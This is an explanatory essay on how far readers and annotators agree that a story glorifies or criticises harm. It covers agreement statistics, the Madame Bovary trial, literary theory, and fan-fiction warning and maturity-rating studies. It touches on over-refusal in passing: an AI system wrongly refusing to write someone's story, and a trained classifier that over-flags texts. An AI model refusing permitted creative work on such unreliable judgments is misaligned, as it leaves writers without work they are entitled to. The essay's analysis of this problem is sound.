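# Do readers agree on whether fiction glorifies or criticises harm? Annotation evidence and what it means for AI refusals and model rules

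## What annotators are asked to judge, and how their agreement is measured

Glorification, in rules for media and AI systems, means presenting a harmful act, person or way of life as admirable or desirable. Social media platforms, film raters and AI developers use this word, or similar ones such as "endorse" and "glamorise", to separate the stories they restrict from stories that show the same harm neutrally or critically. An AI developer can write the distinction into a model specification, the document that sets out how its model should behave, or use it to train a refusal classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples which requests or outputs to block. Either way, the rule works predictably only to the extent that readers agree on whether a given story glorifies harm.

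Researchers measure agreement by having several annotators (people, or models standing in for them) label the same texts independently, then counting how often the labels match. No published study seems to have asked annotators directly whether a written story glorifies or criticises the harm in it. The evidence comes from studies that asked related questions, so what each agreement figure shows depends on the exact question asked.

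### Four questions about one passage

Take an invented passage in which a bank robber tells his own story:

> I said good morning to the cashier before I showed her the gun, because my mother raised me properly. She cried a little, so I told her a joke, and I swear she nearly laughed. I was out in ninety seconds with forty thousand dollars. By supper I was over the border eating oysters, and nobody has ever come looking for me.

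An annotator could face any of four questions about it:

1. Does the passage depict harm?
2. How severe is the harm?
3. Does a character approve of it?
4. Does the work approve of it?

Almost anyone would say that the passage depicts harm, since a man threatens a woman with a gun and takes money. Annotators could more easily disagree about how severe the harm is. Nobody fires a shot, but the cashier weeps, so one annotator might choose "mild" and another "serious", though both would be rating the same events on the same scale. The narrator clearly approves of what he did, since he is proud of his manners, his speed and his dinner.

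Judging whether the work presents the robbery approvingly is much harder. One annotator reads it as a comic caper and answers yes, because the robber is funny, the money buys oysters and the police never arrive. Another notices the crying cashier and the line "I swear she nearly laughed", and concludes that the author is exposing a man who cannot see what he did. Both have read every word and could list the same facts. More pages might or might not settle their disagreement.

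A work can also approve of an act in two ways. It endorses the act if it presents it as right or acceptable, and glorifies the act if it presents it as admirable or desirable. A war novel can treat a killing as justified and still make it miserable to read about, while a caper can make theft look delightful without suggesting that it is right. Critique is the opposite of both. The work presents the harm to make the reader condemn it or see what is wrong with it.

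Most annotation research on stories deals with depiction and severity. To assign a content warning, annotators judge whether violence or abuse occurs in the text. For a maturity rating, they also judge how much of it there is or how graphic it is. A safety rule that allows depiction but bars glorification depends on whether the work presents the harm approvingly. A story that celebrates a robbery and one that condemns it both depict a robbery, and may well get the same severity score. Annotators could agree perfectly on which stories contain a robbery but split evenly on whether each of those glorifies it. High agreement on content warnings is therefore weak evidence that people would agree when applying a glorification rule.

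### Asking for a judgment, or for the application of a rule

The instructions given to annotators matter as well as the question. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches, using hate speech on Twitter as its example. In descriptive labelling, researchers ask annotators for their own judgment and keep their differences, so the labels serve as a detailed survey of what people believe. In prescriptive labelling, researchers ask annotators to apply one written rule, so a difference between two annotators counts as a mistake by one of them or a gap in the rule.

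The descriptive prompt in their experiment was "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive prompt was "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", and it came with detailed guidelines. For the robber passage, the descriptive version would ask whether the annotator personally feels that it glorifies robbery. The prescriptive version would ask whether it meets a definition, such as that a story glorifies a crime if the criminal tells it, enjoys it and escapes punishment. Two annotators who privately disagree about the passage could both answer yes under that definition. Detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply in the Twitter experiment, but that increase shows that people can follow a rule, not that they agree with how it classifies the text.

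The same agreement score means different things under the two approaches. When annotators give their own judgment, Röttger and colleagues argue, the score can at best measure how subjective the task is, because it does not distinguish careless annotators from those who sincerely hold a minority view. When annotators apply a rule, a low score is a reason to retrain them or rewrite the guidelines. Even rewritten guidelines cannot cover every case, and annotators use their own judgment for the rest. Röttger and colleagues mainly object that most dataset creators choose neither approach, so the labels neither record a range of beliefs in a usable way nor apply one belief consistently.

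Descriptive labelling also needs many annotators if its results are to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues cite a toxicity study that recruited 641 annotators but could afford only 15 texts. Most datasets have far fewer annotators per text. Two or three readers per story can show that readers disagree, but they are too few to show much about how the public divides.

### Agreement beyond chance

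The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. But people who label at random also match some of the time. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey by Artstein and Poesio, gives an extreme example in which 95% of items belong to one of two categories. Two annotators who label at random in those proportions will match on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90%, which looks excellent, is slightly worse than guessing.

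Chance-corrected coefficients deal with this. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, the share of texts on which the two labels match. The chance agreement, p_e, is the share expected to match if each annotator assigned "yes" and "no" at their actual rates but ignored the texts. The numerator is how far the observed agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means the labels matched less often than expected by chance.

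Suppose two annotators read 100 stories and flag those that, in their view, glorify robbery. Both flag 10 stories, the first alone flags another 10, the second alone flags a different 10, and neither flags the other 70. They match on 10 + 70 = 80 stories, so p_o is 0.80. Each annotator flagged 20 stories in all. By chance they would both flag 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of the stories and both pass over 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, so p_e is 0.68. Then

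κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

Of the 30 stories that at least one annotator flagged, both flagged only 10. That fraction is more useful than the 80% for finding out which stories glorify robbery, because most of the 80% comes from the 70 stories that neither annotator flagged. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) reports the same two figures, 80% and 0.375, for raters choosing which studies to include in a review, so the example is realistic.

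Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Its general form, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, works through step by step, is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement. For two annotators and a yes/no label, it is the share of texts on which they differ, which is 0.20 in the robbery example. D_e is the disagreement expected if the labels had nothing to do with the texts. It is the probability that two labels drawn from the pool of all 200 (40 "yes" and 160 "no") differ, which is 2 × 40 × 160 / (200 × 199), or about 0.3216. α is therefore 0.378, nearly the same as κ. Alpha also works with any number of annotators, missing labels and ordered scales, which is useful when different stories have different readers.

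Kappa and α differ when one annotator is stricter than the other. Suppose both flag the same 10 stories as before, but the first annotator flags another 20 and the second flags no others. Raw agreement is still 80% and the pool still holds 40 flags, so α stays at 0.378. Kappa rises to 0.41, because chance agreement computed from each person's own rate drops to 0.66. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, criticise kappa because systematic disagreement, which is evidence of unreliability, raises the score. Judgements of glorification could easily produce this pattern, if one annotator flags every story in which a criminal goes unpunished and another flags only open praise. In practice the gap between the coefficients is usually small, and Artstein and Poesio show that it shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

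How near misses are counted can make a much larger difference. In Hayes and Krippendorff's worked example, five people rated how newspaper articles portrayed the challenger in an election, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. For the same ratings, α is 0.76 if close ratings get partial credit and 0.48 if every mismatch counts equally. Severity ratings on a scale can get partial credit but yes/no verdicts on glorification can't, so some of the gap between the two kinds of study may come from how agreement is calculated.

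### Rare labels

Annotators will probably flag few stories in an ordinary collection as glorifying harm, and that rarity alone changes the agreement coefficients. In the table, raw agreement stays at 80% and the number of disputed stories stays at 20. Only the number of stories that both annotators flag changes.

| | Common label | Rare label | No shared flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 40 | 10 | 0 |
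| Only the first flags | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second flags | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% | 82% |
| κ | 0.60 | 0.375 | −0.11 |
| Shared flags, out of stories with any flag | 40 of 60 | 10 of 30 | 0 of 20 |

When the label is common, each annotator flags half the stories, so chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 and κ is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. As the label gets rarer, "no" becomes a safer guess, chance agreement rises towards the observed 80%, and κ falls. In the last column, the annotators never flag the same story but still match on 80% of them. Real data can show the same pattern. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automated extraction of legal reasoning, ratings of the form of summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but κ was −0.11.

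Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect of the formula, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) sets out both sides. The statistician Kilem Gwet objects that the usual estimate of chance agreement unreasonably assumes that annotators assigned all the labels at random. Kraemer and colleagues answer that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when nearly all the subjects are alike.

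Artstein and Poesio make a good algebraic case for the low scores. When two annotators flag equally often, κ equals the share of one annotator's flagged stories that the other also flags, minus the share of one annotator's unflagged stories that the other flags. For the common label that is 40/50 − 10/50 = 0.60. For the rare label it is 10/20 − 10/80 = 0.375. The drop reflects weaker agreement on flagged stories. When one annotator flags a story, the chance that the other does too falls from four in five to one in two. A rule against glorification acts on the flagged stories, so κ's sensitivity to them is mostly an advantage for this subject.

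Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, uses a different baseline that penalises rare labels less. It would give about 0.76 to the pair in the last column, even though they never flagged the same story. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that AC1 can be positive even when annotators draw their labels independently from the same lopsided distribution. It recommends reporting agreement on "yes" and agreement on "no" separately for each label, next to any overall coefficient. For the rare label in the table, agreement is 50% on "yes" and 87.5% on "no", which is more informative than either the overall agreement of 80% or the coefficient of 0.375.

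Kappa stops being informative when nearly every item gets the same label. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), which sorts prompts from tests of malicious coding into requests for code and requests for knowledge, has a set of 473 prompts that all received the same consensus label. The judges agreed 97.5% of the time on average, but chance agreement (p_e) was close to 1, which puts kappa's denominator close to zero, so the result means little. *RedactionBench* (2026) shows that alpha fails in the same way for passages that nearly always, or almost never, call for redaction. A study that gave annotators only violent thrillers and asked whether each depicts harm would have the same problem.

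Rarity explains only part of the low agreement scores on questions of attitude. *PoliTok-DE* (Ruiz, Nanz and colleagues, 2025) had annotators answer yes/no questions about deleted TikTok posts from a German state election. On whether a post conveyed intolerance, 20.5% of answers were yes, raw agreement was 79.7% and α was 0.48. On whether it conveyed fun or humour, 62.9% of answers were yes, and α was higher, at 0.55, despite lower raw agreement of 75.8%. These two results fit the pattern in the table. But a question about a post's subject rather than its attitude, whether it referred to the state of Saxony, reached a much higher α of 0.74, even though yes answers were about as rare (19.2%) as for intolerance.

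The annotators judged whether each political post expressed a denial of equal status and a refusal to accept other views or cultures. This is quite different from judging whether a story approves of what its characters do, but both are judgments about the stance of a whole work. Agreement scores stayed below the usual standards even after the researchers had revised their instructions and discussed the disagreements repeatedly.

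Readers may disagree about intention even in a single sentence. In *CATs are Fuzzy PETs*, Gavidia, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked five annotators whether a marked term in each of 500 sentences was a euphemism. Average raw agreement was 71.7% and α was 0.415. Annotators sometimes labelled a word differently even though they agreed on its meaning, as with "slim", which they all took to mean "skinny". The researchers suspect that differing guesses about what the speaker intended played a part. Euphemism is very different from glorification, but readers of the robber passage could likewise agree on what the words mean and disagree on what the author is doing with them.

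### Cut-offs

Two sets of thresholds dominate the literature. The stricter comes from Krippendorff: 0.80 or above counts as reliable, and values from about 0.67 up to 0.80 allow tentative conclusions. The more lenient is a table of verbal labels from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| κ | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0–0.20 | Slight |
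| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch's table and Krippendorff's standard give very different impressions of the same data. The invented annotators with the common label scored 0.60, which is "moderate" agreement by the table but too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. Researchers also use the table's labels loosely. Gavidia and colleagues call their 0.415 "fair", though it is just inside the "moderate" band.

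Neither set of thresholds is based on a derivation. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists classified the same patients for multiple sclerosis. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff first proposed 0.67 tentatively, in 1980. He later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio write that deciding how much agreement is enough remains "little more than a black art".

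Small samples also make α less certain. The election-coverage ratings with an α of 0.76 came from only 40 articles, so Hayes and Krippendorff resampled the data to estimate how much that figure might vary. They found about a 1% chance that the true reliability is below 0.70 and about a 95% chance that it is below 0.80, so whether the ratings count as reliable enough depends almost entirely on the minimum the researcher chose.

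The minimum acceptable level of agreement depends on what the labels are for, according to the University of York's notes on *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*. A historian estimating what share of crime novels glamorise theft can tolerate many disputed labels if the errors roughly cancel out. But when an AI system wrongly refuses to write someone's story, errors in other cases don't make up for it. Disagreement among annotators also affects the decisions of any classifier trained on their labels.

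A high agreement score would not settle whether a passage glorifies harm either. Agreement shows that annotators apply a label consistently, but Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Two annotators who see any charming criminal as a hero would always agree about the bank robber, even if the author wrote the passage to make readers think about the cashier.

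## Theory: why careful readers can reach opposite verdicts on one story

In January 1857 two lawyers argued before a Paris criminal court about whether Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* celebrated adultery or condemned it. The *Revue de Paris*, a literary magazine, had published the novel in six instalments the previous autumn. Its heroine, Emma, the bored wife of a country doctor, takes two lovers, runs up ruinous debts and poisons herself. The state charged Flaubert, the magazine's manager and its printer with offending public and religious morals. The judges had to rule only on that charge, but the prosecutor, Ernest Pinard, made the glorification of adultery central to his case.

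### One passage, two readings

The passage at issue comes just after Emma first sleeps with Rodolphe, a local landowner. She looks in the mirror, wonders at her own face and repeats "I have a lover! a lover!" The narration continues: "She was entering upon marvels where all would be passion, ecstasy, delirium." In *The Public vs. M. Gustave Flaubert*, an English transcript of the trial, Pinard tells the court that Emma felt no remorse and "sang the song of adultery". He considers this more dangerous than the adultery itself.

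Jules Sénard, the defence lawyer, read the same lines as the first stage of a warning. Nobody feels remorse when they first do wrong, he argued, so a novelist who made Emma feel it would be untrue to nature. Her remorse and disgust come later, after she has grown afraid of losing Rodolphe and he has tired of her. Sénard summed up the book's idea as "the excitation of virtue through the horror of vice".

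Pinard and Sénard disagreed in the same way about other parts of the novel. Pinard took a later line, that Emma "found again in adultery all the platitudes of marriage", as an insult to marriage. Sénard read it as a warning to unhappy wives that a lover would bring them the same tedium, and scorn as well. Pinard denied that Emma's death was a punishment, because she died young and beautiful, at a time she chose. Sénard called her death hideous and told the court that the poet Lamartine had found the punishment excessive.

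Both lawyers believed that adultery was wrong, so they weren't disagreeing about its morality. The magazine had cut some scenes, but the cuts are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the two men drew opposite conclusions from passages it had printed. But both were advocates trying to win a case. The trial shows that one text can support two detailed and opposed readings, but it isn't evidence of how often ordinary readers would disagree.

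On 7 February the court acquitted the defendants but did not decide which reading was right. It rebuked Flaubert at length for his realism and held that literature should improve its readers, not merely disgust them with vice. But it also noted that he professed respect for decency and had evidently worked hard on the book, and it ruled that the offence had not been sufficiently proved.

### Free indirect style and the implied author

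Much of the trouble came from free indirect style, a technique that reports a character's thoughts in the narrator's third person and past tense, without a tag such as "she thought". One sentence in the mirror scene begins "So at last she was to know those joys of love". Emma would have thought "At last I am going to know those joys of love". The sentence expresses Emma's excitement in the narrator's grammar, and the reader cannot tell from it whether the narrator shares that excitement. Wall (2016) writes in *Flaubert's Crime* that this ambiguity made Flaubert appear "in collusion" with Emma.

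The German literary theorist Hans Robert Jauss concluded that Pinard had misread the scene, taking Emma's thoughts for the narrator's objective description. If so, explaining the narrative technique to him would have settled the dispute. Holm objects in *Polyphonie et esthétique de la réception* that Pinard knew whose thoughts they were, because he told the court that *she* glorifies adultery. Pinard was scandalised that no moralising author stepped in to correct her.

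Holm is right about that sentence, but Pinard also went further. A few minutes later he told the judges that "the author" shows them the poetry of adultery. He had moved from a character's approval to the work's approval, the third and fourth questions about the bank robber's story in the previous section. To connect them, he argued that nobody in the book condemns Emma. Her husband loves her all the more after reading her lovers' letters. The pharmacist, who stands for public opinion, is ridiculous, and so is the priest. Pinard said he was wrong if anyone could find one wise character or one line that condemned her. Sénard instead drew his conclusion from what happens to Emma, and the novel contains no instruction to prefer one method to the other.

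Later sections cover studies that measure whether readers agree on who is speaking. Agreement on that point would not have settled this trial.

The American critic Wayne Booth supplied the standard terms for this problem in *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961). The implied author is the version of the author that a reader infers from all the choices in a work, as distinct from both the narrator and the historical person. A narrator is reliable if he speaks and acts in line with the implied author's values, and unreliable if he doesn't. In the robbery passage, if the implied author shares the robber's pride, the robber is a reliable narrator and the passage glorifies what he did. If the implied author is appalled by him, he is unreliable, and his good manners are part of the passage's criticism of him.

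Booth's terms make the question precise, but a reader trying to answer it can reason in a circle. She judges the narrator by the implied author's values, but she has to infer those values largely from what the narrator tells her. Clues such as a weeping cashier or an ironic ending can break the circle if readers notice them and give them similar weight. Booth knew that readers often don't, and one of his examples was James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*, where critics could not agree on how far Joyce is mocking his young hero.

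The distinction also explains why asking the author is a poor way to settle the disagreement. Flaubert's lawyer, Sénard, was an old friend of Flaubert's father and assured the court that he knew his client's thought and intentions. But this was evidence about Flaubert, and a novel can convey an attitude its author didn't intend.

### Gaut's account of endorsement

In *The Ethical Criticism of Art*, the philosopher Berys Gaut offers a more direct definition, arguing that a work shows its attitude in the responses it prescribes to its audience. Harsh, atonal music in a horror film prescribes fear. *Jane Eyre* prescribes wanting things to go well for the heroine. The Marquis de Sade's *Juliette* approves of torture by inviting its readers to find it attractive and funny.

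This account usefully separates endorsement from depiction, since two novels can describe the same torture, one prescribing delight and the other horror. It also separates the work's attitude from the audience's reaction. Gaut notes that a horror film may fail to frighten and a comedy may fail to amuse, and the same goes for moral responses. A novel can prescribe disgust at a murderer whom half its readers admire. A survey of readers' feelings therefore does not measure endorsement in Gaut's sense.

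But Gaut's definition of endorsement would not have helped the Paris judges much. Both lawyers could have accepted it, with Pinard arguing that the mirror scene prescribes delight in adultery and Sénard that it prescribes pity for a woman deceiving herself. Readers must still infer which response a work prescribes from the same tone, plot and narration that divided the lawyers.

*Fatal prescription*, a critique of Gaut's argument, holds that the word "prescribe" is ambiguous, and that in one sense a work prescribes a response merely by trying to elicit it. The robbery passage surely tries to make readers smile, so in that sense it prescribes amusement. It is much less clear whether the passage also presents amusement as the fitting response to an armed robbery. A story can charm its readers on the first page so that they feel ashamed of themselves on the last. An annotator who read only the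 first page of such a story would report a different prescribed response from one who read to the end.

### What kind of word "glorify" is

Readers who agree on a work's attitude may still disagree about whether to call it glorification. One reason is that "glorify" is what philosophers call a thick concept, a word that describes and evaluates at once. Bernard Williams made the term familiar in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), with examples such as "courage" and "brutality". Calling an act brutal describes what happened and also condemns it.

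To say that a work glorifies something is to say that it presents the thing as admirable and, in ordinary use, that the thing doesn't deserve admiration. People rarely complain that a novel glorifies kindness. Take a novel about a resistance fighter who assassinates an officer of an occupying army, written throughout in a tone of open admiration. A reader who thinks the killing was heroic calls the book a tribute. Another reader, who sees the same admiration in the book but thinks the killing was murder, says that it glorifies murder.

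Philosophers dispute whether a thick concept separates into a neutral description and a verdict. R. M. Hare thought it does, which would mean that a rule-writer could in principle replace "glorify" with a checklist of features that anyone can observe. John McDowell argued that an outsider who didn't grasp the values behind such a word could not predict how its users would apply it to new cases. His argument implies that the checklist would match people's verdicts on the stories it was based on but diverge from them on new ones.

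The word is also vague, meaning it has borderline cases and no sharp boundary. If an editor added one admiring sentence at a time to a flat police report of the robbery, the report would eventually glorify the robber, but no single sentence would make the difference. Readers also have to weigh other features, such as the robber's charm, the victim's suffering and whether the robber gets away with it, and ordinary usage does not fix how much each counts.

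In *Procès intenté à Flaubert (Mme Bovary)* (2003), a French text of his speech, Pinard similarly conceded that his own charge, "offences to public morals and to religion", was a little vague and a little elastic. He assured the judges that upright and practical minds would easily agree on what it meant, and Sénard then argued for four hours.

### Three sources of dispute

Readers can therefore disagree about whether a story glorifies harm because they differ on the facts of the text, on what counts as "glorifying", or in their values.

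Readers can disagree about the facts of a text, such as who is speaking, what happens and what attitude the work takes. Most of the Bovary trial was about such disagreements. In principle, one reader can change another's mind by pointing to a line.

Readers can agree fully about what a text says and still have a boundary dispute. Pinard anticipated one when he argued that even a moral ending would not excuse lascivious detail, because it would leave the poison within everyone's reach and the remedy within the reach of few. The question he raised was how much weight an ending should carry against the scenes before it. Such a dispute shrinks or disappears if both sides adopt the same stipulated definition.

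The novel's first critics illustrate a clash of values better than the lawyers do. Holm compares the reviews by Charles Baudelaire and Charles-Augustin Sainte-Beuve. Both thought Flaubert was hard on Emma, but Baudelaire still found her "truly great". Sainte-Beuve blamed her for never learning to bear boredom, and he complained that the novel had no good character to console the reader. Baudelaire replied to such complaints that a real work of art needs no speech for the prosecution. The two critics disagreed about what deserves admiration and what a novel should give its readers, and quoting the text or defining terms would not have resolved that disagreement.

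### Why annotators disagree

Annotation researchers have sorted disagreements in a similar way. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) examined 2,574 English tweets about covid-19, US elections and Black Lives Matter. Five crowd workers had split four to one or three to two over whether each tweet was offensive, and a trained linguist assigned each split a likely reason. The table gives the four categories of reasons and their counts. Its last two columns apply the categories to stories, which Sandri and colleagues did not study.

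| Reason | Disputed tweets | Equivalent for a story | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloppy annotation | 12 (0.5%) | An annotator skims and picks the wrong label | Training and attention checks |
| Missing information | 360 (14%) | An annotator reads one chapter without the ending | More context |
| Ambiguity | 503 (20%) | The delight may be Emma's alone or the narrator's too | Training or context, in part |
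| Subjectivity | 1,699 (66%) | Annotators differ on what deserves admiration | Neither |

The ambiguity category includes irony, metaphor and reported speech, where an annotator may take quoted words for the writer's own. Reported speech was the main reason for disagreement in 82 of about 1,750 disputed tweets in one part of the data. It is the closest equivalent in a tweet to Emma's thoughts in the mirror scene. Annotators can learn to recognise reported speech and free indirect style, but they still can't tell whether the narrator shares the character's feelings when the text leaves that open.

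Context also settles only some disagreements. Sénard complained that Pinard had picked out about one line in five hundred, and he responded by reading the surrounding passages aloud. That answered some of Pinard's points, but the two men also disagreed about lines they both quoted.

Subjectivity would survive both training and context. Prescriptive labelling can make the labels match, but it leaves the annotators' values as they were.

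The proportions in the table should not be applied to fiction. Many of the subjective cases arose from swearing or divisive politics, and strict quality control had already removed most careless workers. The linguist also inferred the reasons from the tweets, without asking the people who had disagreed. About 40% of the tweets had more than one plausible reason, and the table counts only the first. When a second linguist classified 200 of the tweets, their agreement (κ) was 0.591, below the 0.67 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions.

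Sandri and colleagues' four categories also have no place for disagreement caused by a vague or imprecise annotation scheme, although an earlier list of reasons that they cite includes it. Two annotators might share the same reading of a story and the same values, and differ only on how much admiration counts as "glorifying". Their disagreement would probably be classed as subjectivity, which would make a badly worded question look like a difference between people.

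*Consistency is Key* (2023) suggests separating some of these reasons by measuring whether annotators agree with themselves over time, as well as with each other. If a reader says in March that a story glorifies robbery and in April that it doesn't, her disagreement with other readers probably reflects a hard case or a lapse of attention. If she gives the same answer both times, the disagreement more likely reflects a settled difference of view.

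### Mistaken readings

None of this shows that every reading is equally good. People can disagree about the answer to a long division problem even though it has only one correct answer. To conclude from readers' disagreement that there is no correct answer, one has to show that they had the same evidence and that none of them made a mistake.

Pinard, the prosecutor, made a plain mistake about the novel at the trial. In the French text of his speech, he asks whether Emma loved her husband or tried to love him, and answers no. When Sénard announced that he would respond to this, Pinard interrupted and, instead of defending his answer, said he had claimed only that she did not succeed. Sénard then read out the page where she recites passionate verses to Charles by moonlight, hoping to fall in love with him, which shows that she did try.

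Whole readings can fail in the same way. In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift's narrator recommends that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. Near the end he lists a series of sensible reforms and angrily refuses to hear of them, which an ironic reading explains better than one that takes the pamphlet as an endorsement of cannibalism. By the same test, both lawyers in Paris overstated their case. Pinard's claim that not one line counts against adultery is hard to reconcile with the sentence about adultery's platitudes, and Sénard's tidy moral lesson is hard to reconcile with a book whose spokesmen for religion and public opinion are both absurd.

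The strength of this reply depends on the source of the dispute. It is strongest when readers disagree about the facts of the text, because better evidence can expose an error. It is weaker when they disagree about where the boundary of the word lies. Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, while other philosophers hold that a borderline claim is neither true nor false. On either view, an annotator cannot settle a borderline story. When readers disagree about values, the reply depends on whether moral questions have correct answers, which annotation cannot establish.

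Someone must also decide which readings are mistaken. Trained critics are more likely to notice irony and free indirect style, but they also disagree with each other. They split over Joyce's hero, and Baudelaire and Sainte-Beuve, who were among the best readers in France, disagreed about *Madame Bovary*. Lucey's *How You Read Madame Bovary* suggests that the novel can leave readers wondering what their hard-won sophistication is worth. An expert panel could reasonably overrule an annotator who thinks Swift's proposal to eat babies was sincere. Its verdict on the mirror scene would carry much less authority, because experts who understand free indirect style still disagree about what Flaubert did with it.

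## Annotation studies of stories: content warnings and maturity ratings

To measure how often readers disagree as the *Madame Bovary* lawyers did, researchers need many stories, several annotators for each and a fixed question. Researchers have run such studies on amateur fiction from the internet, mostly to build software that warns readers about upsetting content or identifies mature stories. They asked annotators whether a text contained a harm, how graphic it was, or whether a vulnerable reader would need a warning, but never whether the story approved of the harm.

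Agreement in these studies ranges from chance level to nearly perfect. The set-ups differ too much for the scores to be simply averaged into an estimate of how much readers agree.

### Maturity ratings on Wattpad

Raimondo and Rudzicz (2016), in *Sex, drugs, and violence*, report the lowest scores. They took more than 1,000 excerpts from Wattpad, a website where amateurs publish stories, and had three crowd workers annotate each one. The workers had to find segments with "inappropriate" or "mature" content and rate them for sex, substance abuse and violence on a four-point scale:

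1. None: nothing inappropriate.
2. PG: mildly suggestive, and unsuitable for children or a professional setting.
3. Mature: suitable only for a mature audience, like an R-rated film.
4. Adult/XXX: explicit, graphic or disturbing.

Agreement, measured with Fleiss' κ, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.17 for violence, 0.13 for sex and 0.01 for substance abuse. Agreement on substance abuse was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

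These scores are surprisingly low for questions about presence and severity, and the design of the task probably explains much of the disagreement. The workers had to find the segments as well as rate them, and excerpts in the collection averaged 931 words on Wattpad's main site and 1,597 in its section for adults. A worker who skimmed past a line about cocaine would have seemed to disagree with the others about drugs only because he had missed the line.

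The scale also gave workers little guidance, because each level had a one-line definition and the definitions used different standards: who should read the text, what kind of film it resembles, and how explicit or disturbing it is. Workers could reasonably rate a stabbing described in one calm sentence as a 2, a 3 or a 4. The levels also left unclear whether a character's glass of wine counts as substance abuse.

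High ratings were rare too. The annotated data contain 490 ratings above "None" for violence but only 160 for substance abuse, 11 of them at the top level. Disagreements about rare labels lower kappa sharply (see the first section).

Agreement was also low on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Raimondo and Rudzicz calculated correlations between pairs of annotators, and these were only somewhat above 0.20 for sex and violence and below 0.12 for substance abuse. The low Fleiss' κ scores are therefore probably not just a result of κ ignoring the order of the scale, which makes it count a PG rating against a Mature rating as a full disagreement.

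The study is therefore better evidence that three crowd workers with one-line definitions cannot rate long texts dependably than that readers disagree about whether a character takes drugs, for which it is weak evidence. The software that Raimondo and Rudzicz trained on these ratings was similarly unreliable. At its most sensitive setting for sexual content, it flagged 96% of what the workers had marked but correctly left only 10% of the rest unflagged. Raimondo and Rudzicz suggest that disagreement among the workers may partly explain the over-flagging.

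### Warnings for five-sentence passages

*If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues, 2024) is a much more careful study. It used texts from Archive of Our Own (AO3), a large website for fan fiction, which is amateur writing about characters and settings from existing works. Writers there often add trigger warnings, which tell readers about distressing content before they start. A warning covers a whole story, which may be as long as a book, so the researchers wanted to know whether people could identify the passages that called for it.

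The dataset contains 4,135 passages of five sentences each. Harm takes up only a small part of most stories, so the researchers searched for passages with keywords such as "corpse" or "kill". Three annotators, from a group of seven computer science students, judged each passage for one of eight warnings. Four of the warnings concern physical harm (violence, death, war and abduction) and four concern discrimination (racism, homophobia, misogyny and ableism).

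For the death warning, for example, the students were told to imagine a reader who had "suffered through death in the past" and wanted to be warned about it. They read a definition in which death included dead people or creatures, dying and grief, and a passage needed a warning if it would harm a vulnerable reader. They saw one example that needed a warning and one that didn't, then answered yes or no.

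To answer, a student had to decide whether the passage contained death, whether it was serious enough to matter, and how an imagined stranger would feel about it. Students did not have to judge the passage's attitude to death. For the bank robber's story in the first section, the equivalent question would be whether a survivor of an armed robbery would want a warning. A survivor might want one whether the story glorifies or criticises the robbery.

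The table lists the results in order of agreement.

| Warning | Passages | α | Flagged by at least one annotator | Flagged by at least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism | 267 | 0.52 | 69% | 47% |
| Violence | 1,041 | 0.41 | 35% | 18% |
| Death | 544 | 0.36 | 43% | 21% |
| Abduction | 511 | 0.25 | 53% | 26% |
| Ableism | 255 | 0.25 | 66% | 34% |
| Misogyny | 377 | 0.25 | 47% | 21% |
| Homophobia | 313 | 0.24 | 69% | 44% |
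| War | 827 | 0.22 | 34% | 12% |
| All | 4,135 | 0.35 | 46% | 23% |

Every score is below the 0.67 that Krippendorff requires for tentative conclusions. The share of passages that count as needing a warning depends heavily on how many of the three annotators must vote for a warning. It is 46% if one vote is enough, 23% if two are necessary and 9% if all three are. At least one annotator flagged 1,901 passages, but all three flagged only 353 of these, or fewer than one in five.

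Inattention is less likely to explain the disagreement here than on Wattpad. The passages were short, and the students had no deadline and could change earlier answers. They also met the researchers every week for about six weeks to discuss unclear cases. If these discussions affected agreement, they should have raised it.

The students disagreed partly because some were stricter than others. One student flagged 9% of the violence passages, while the other two each flagged 25%. For abduction, one flagged 47% and the other two each flagged 20%. Wiegmann and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in sensitivity and in beliefs about when a warning is necessary.

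Racism had the highest agreement score of any warning, but two features of the study probably make that agreement look better than it was. First, one of the original annotators for racism systematically disagreed with the other two (average κ of −0.13), so the researchers had someone else redo those labels. The scores can't show whether the original annotator was careless, misunderstood the task or sincerely held a minority view. Second, the researchers found many of the racism passages by searching for slurs, and nearly all of those passages got at least two votes for the warning.

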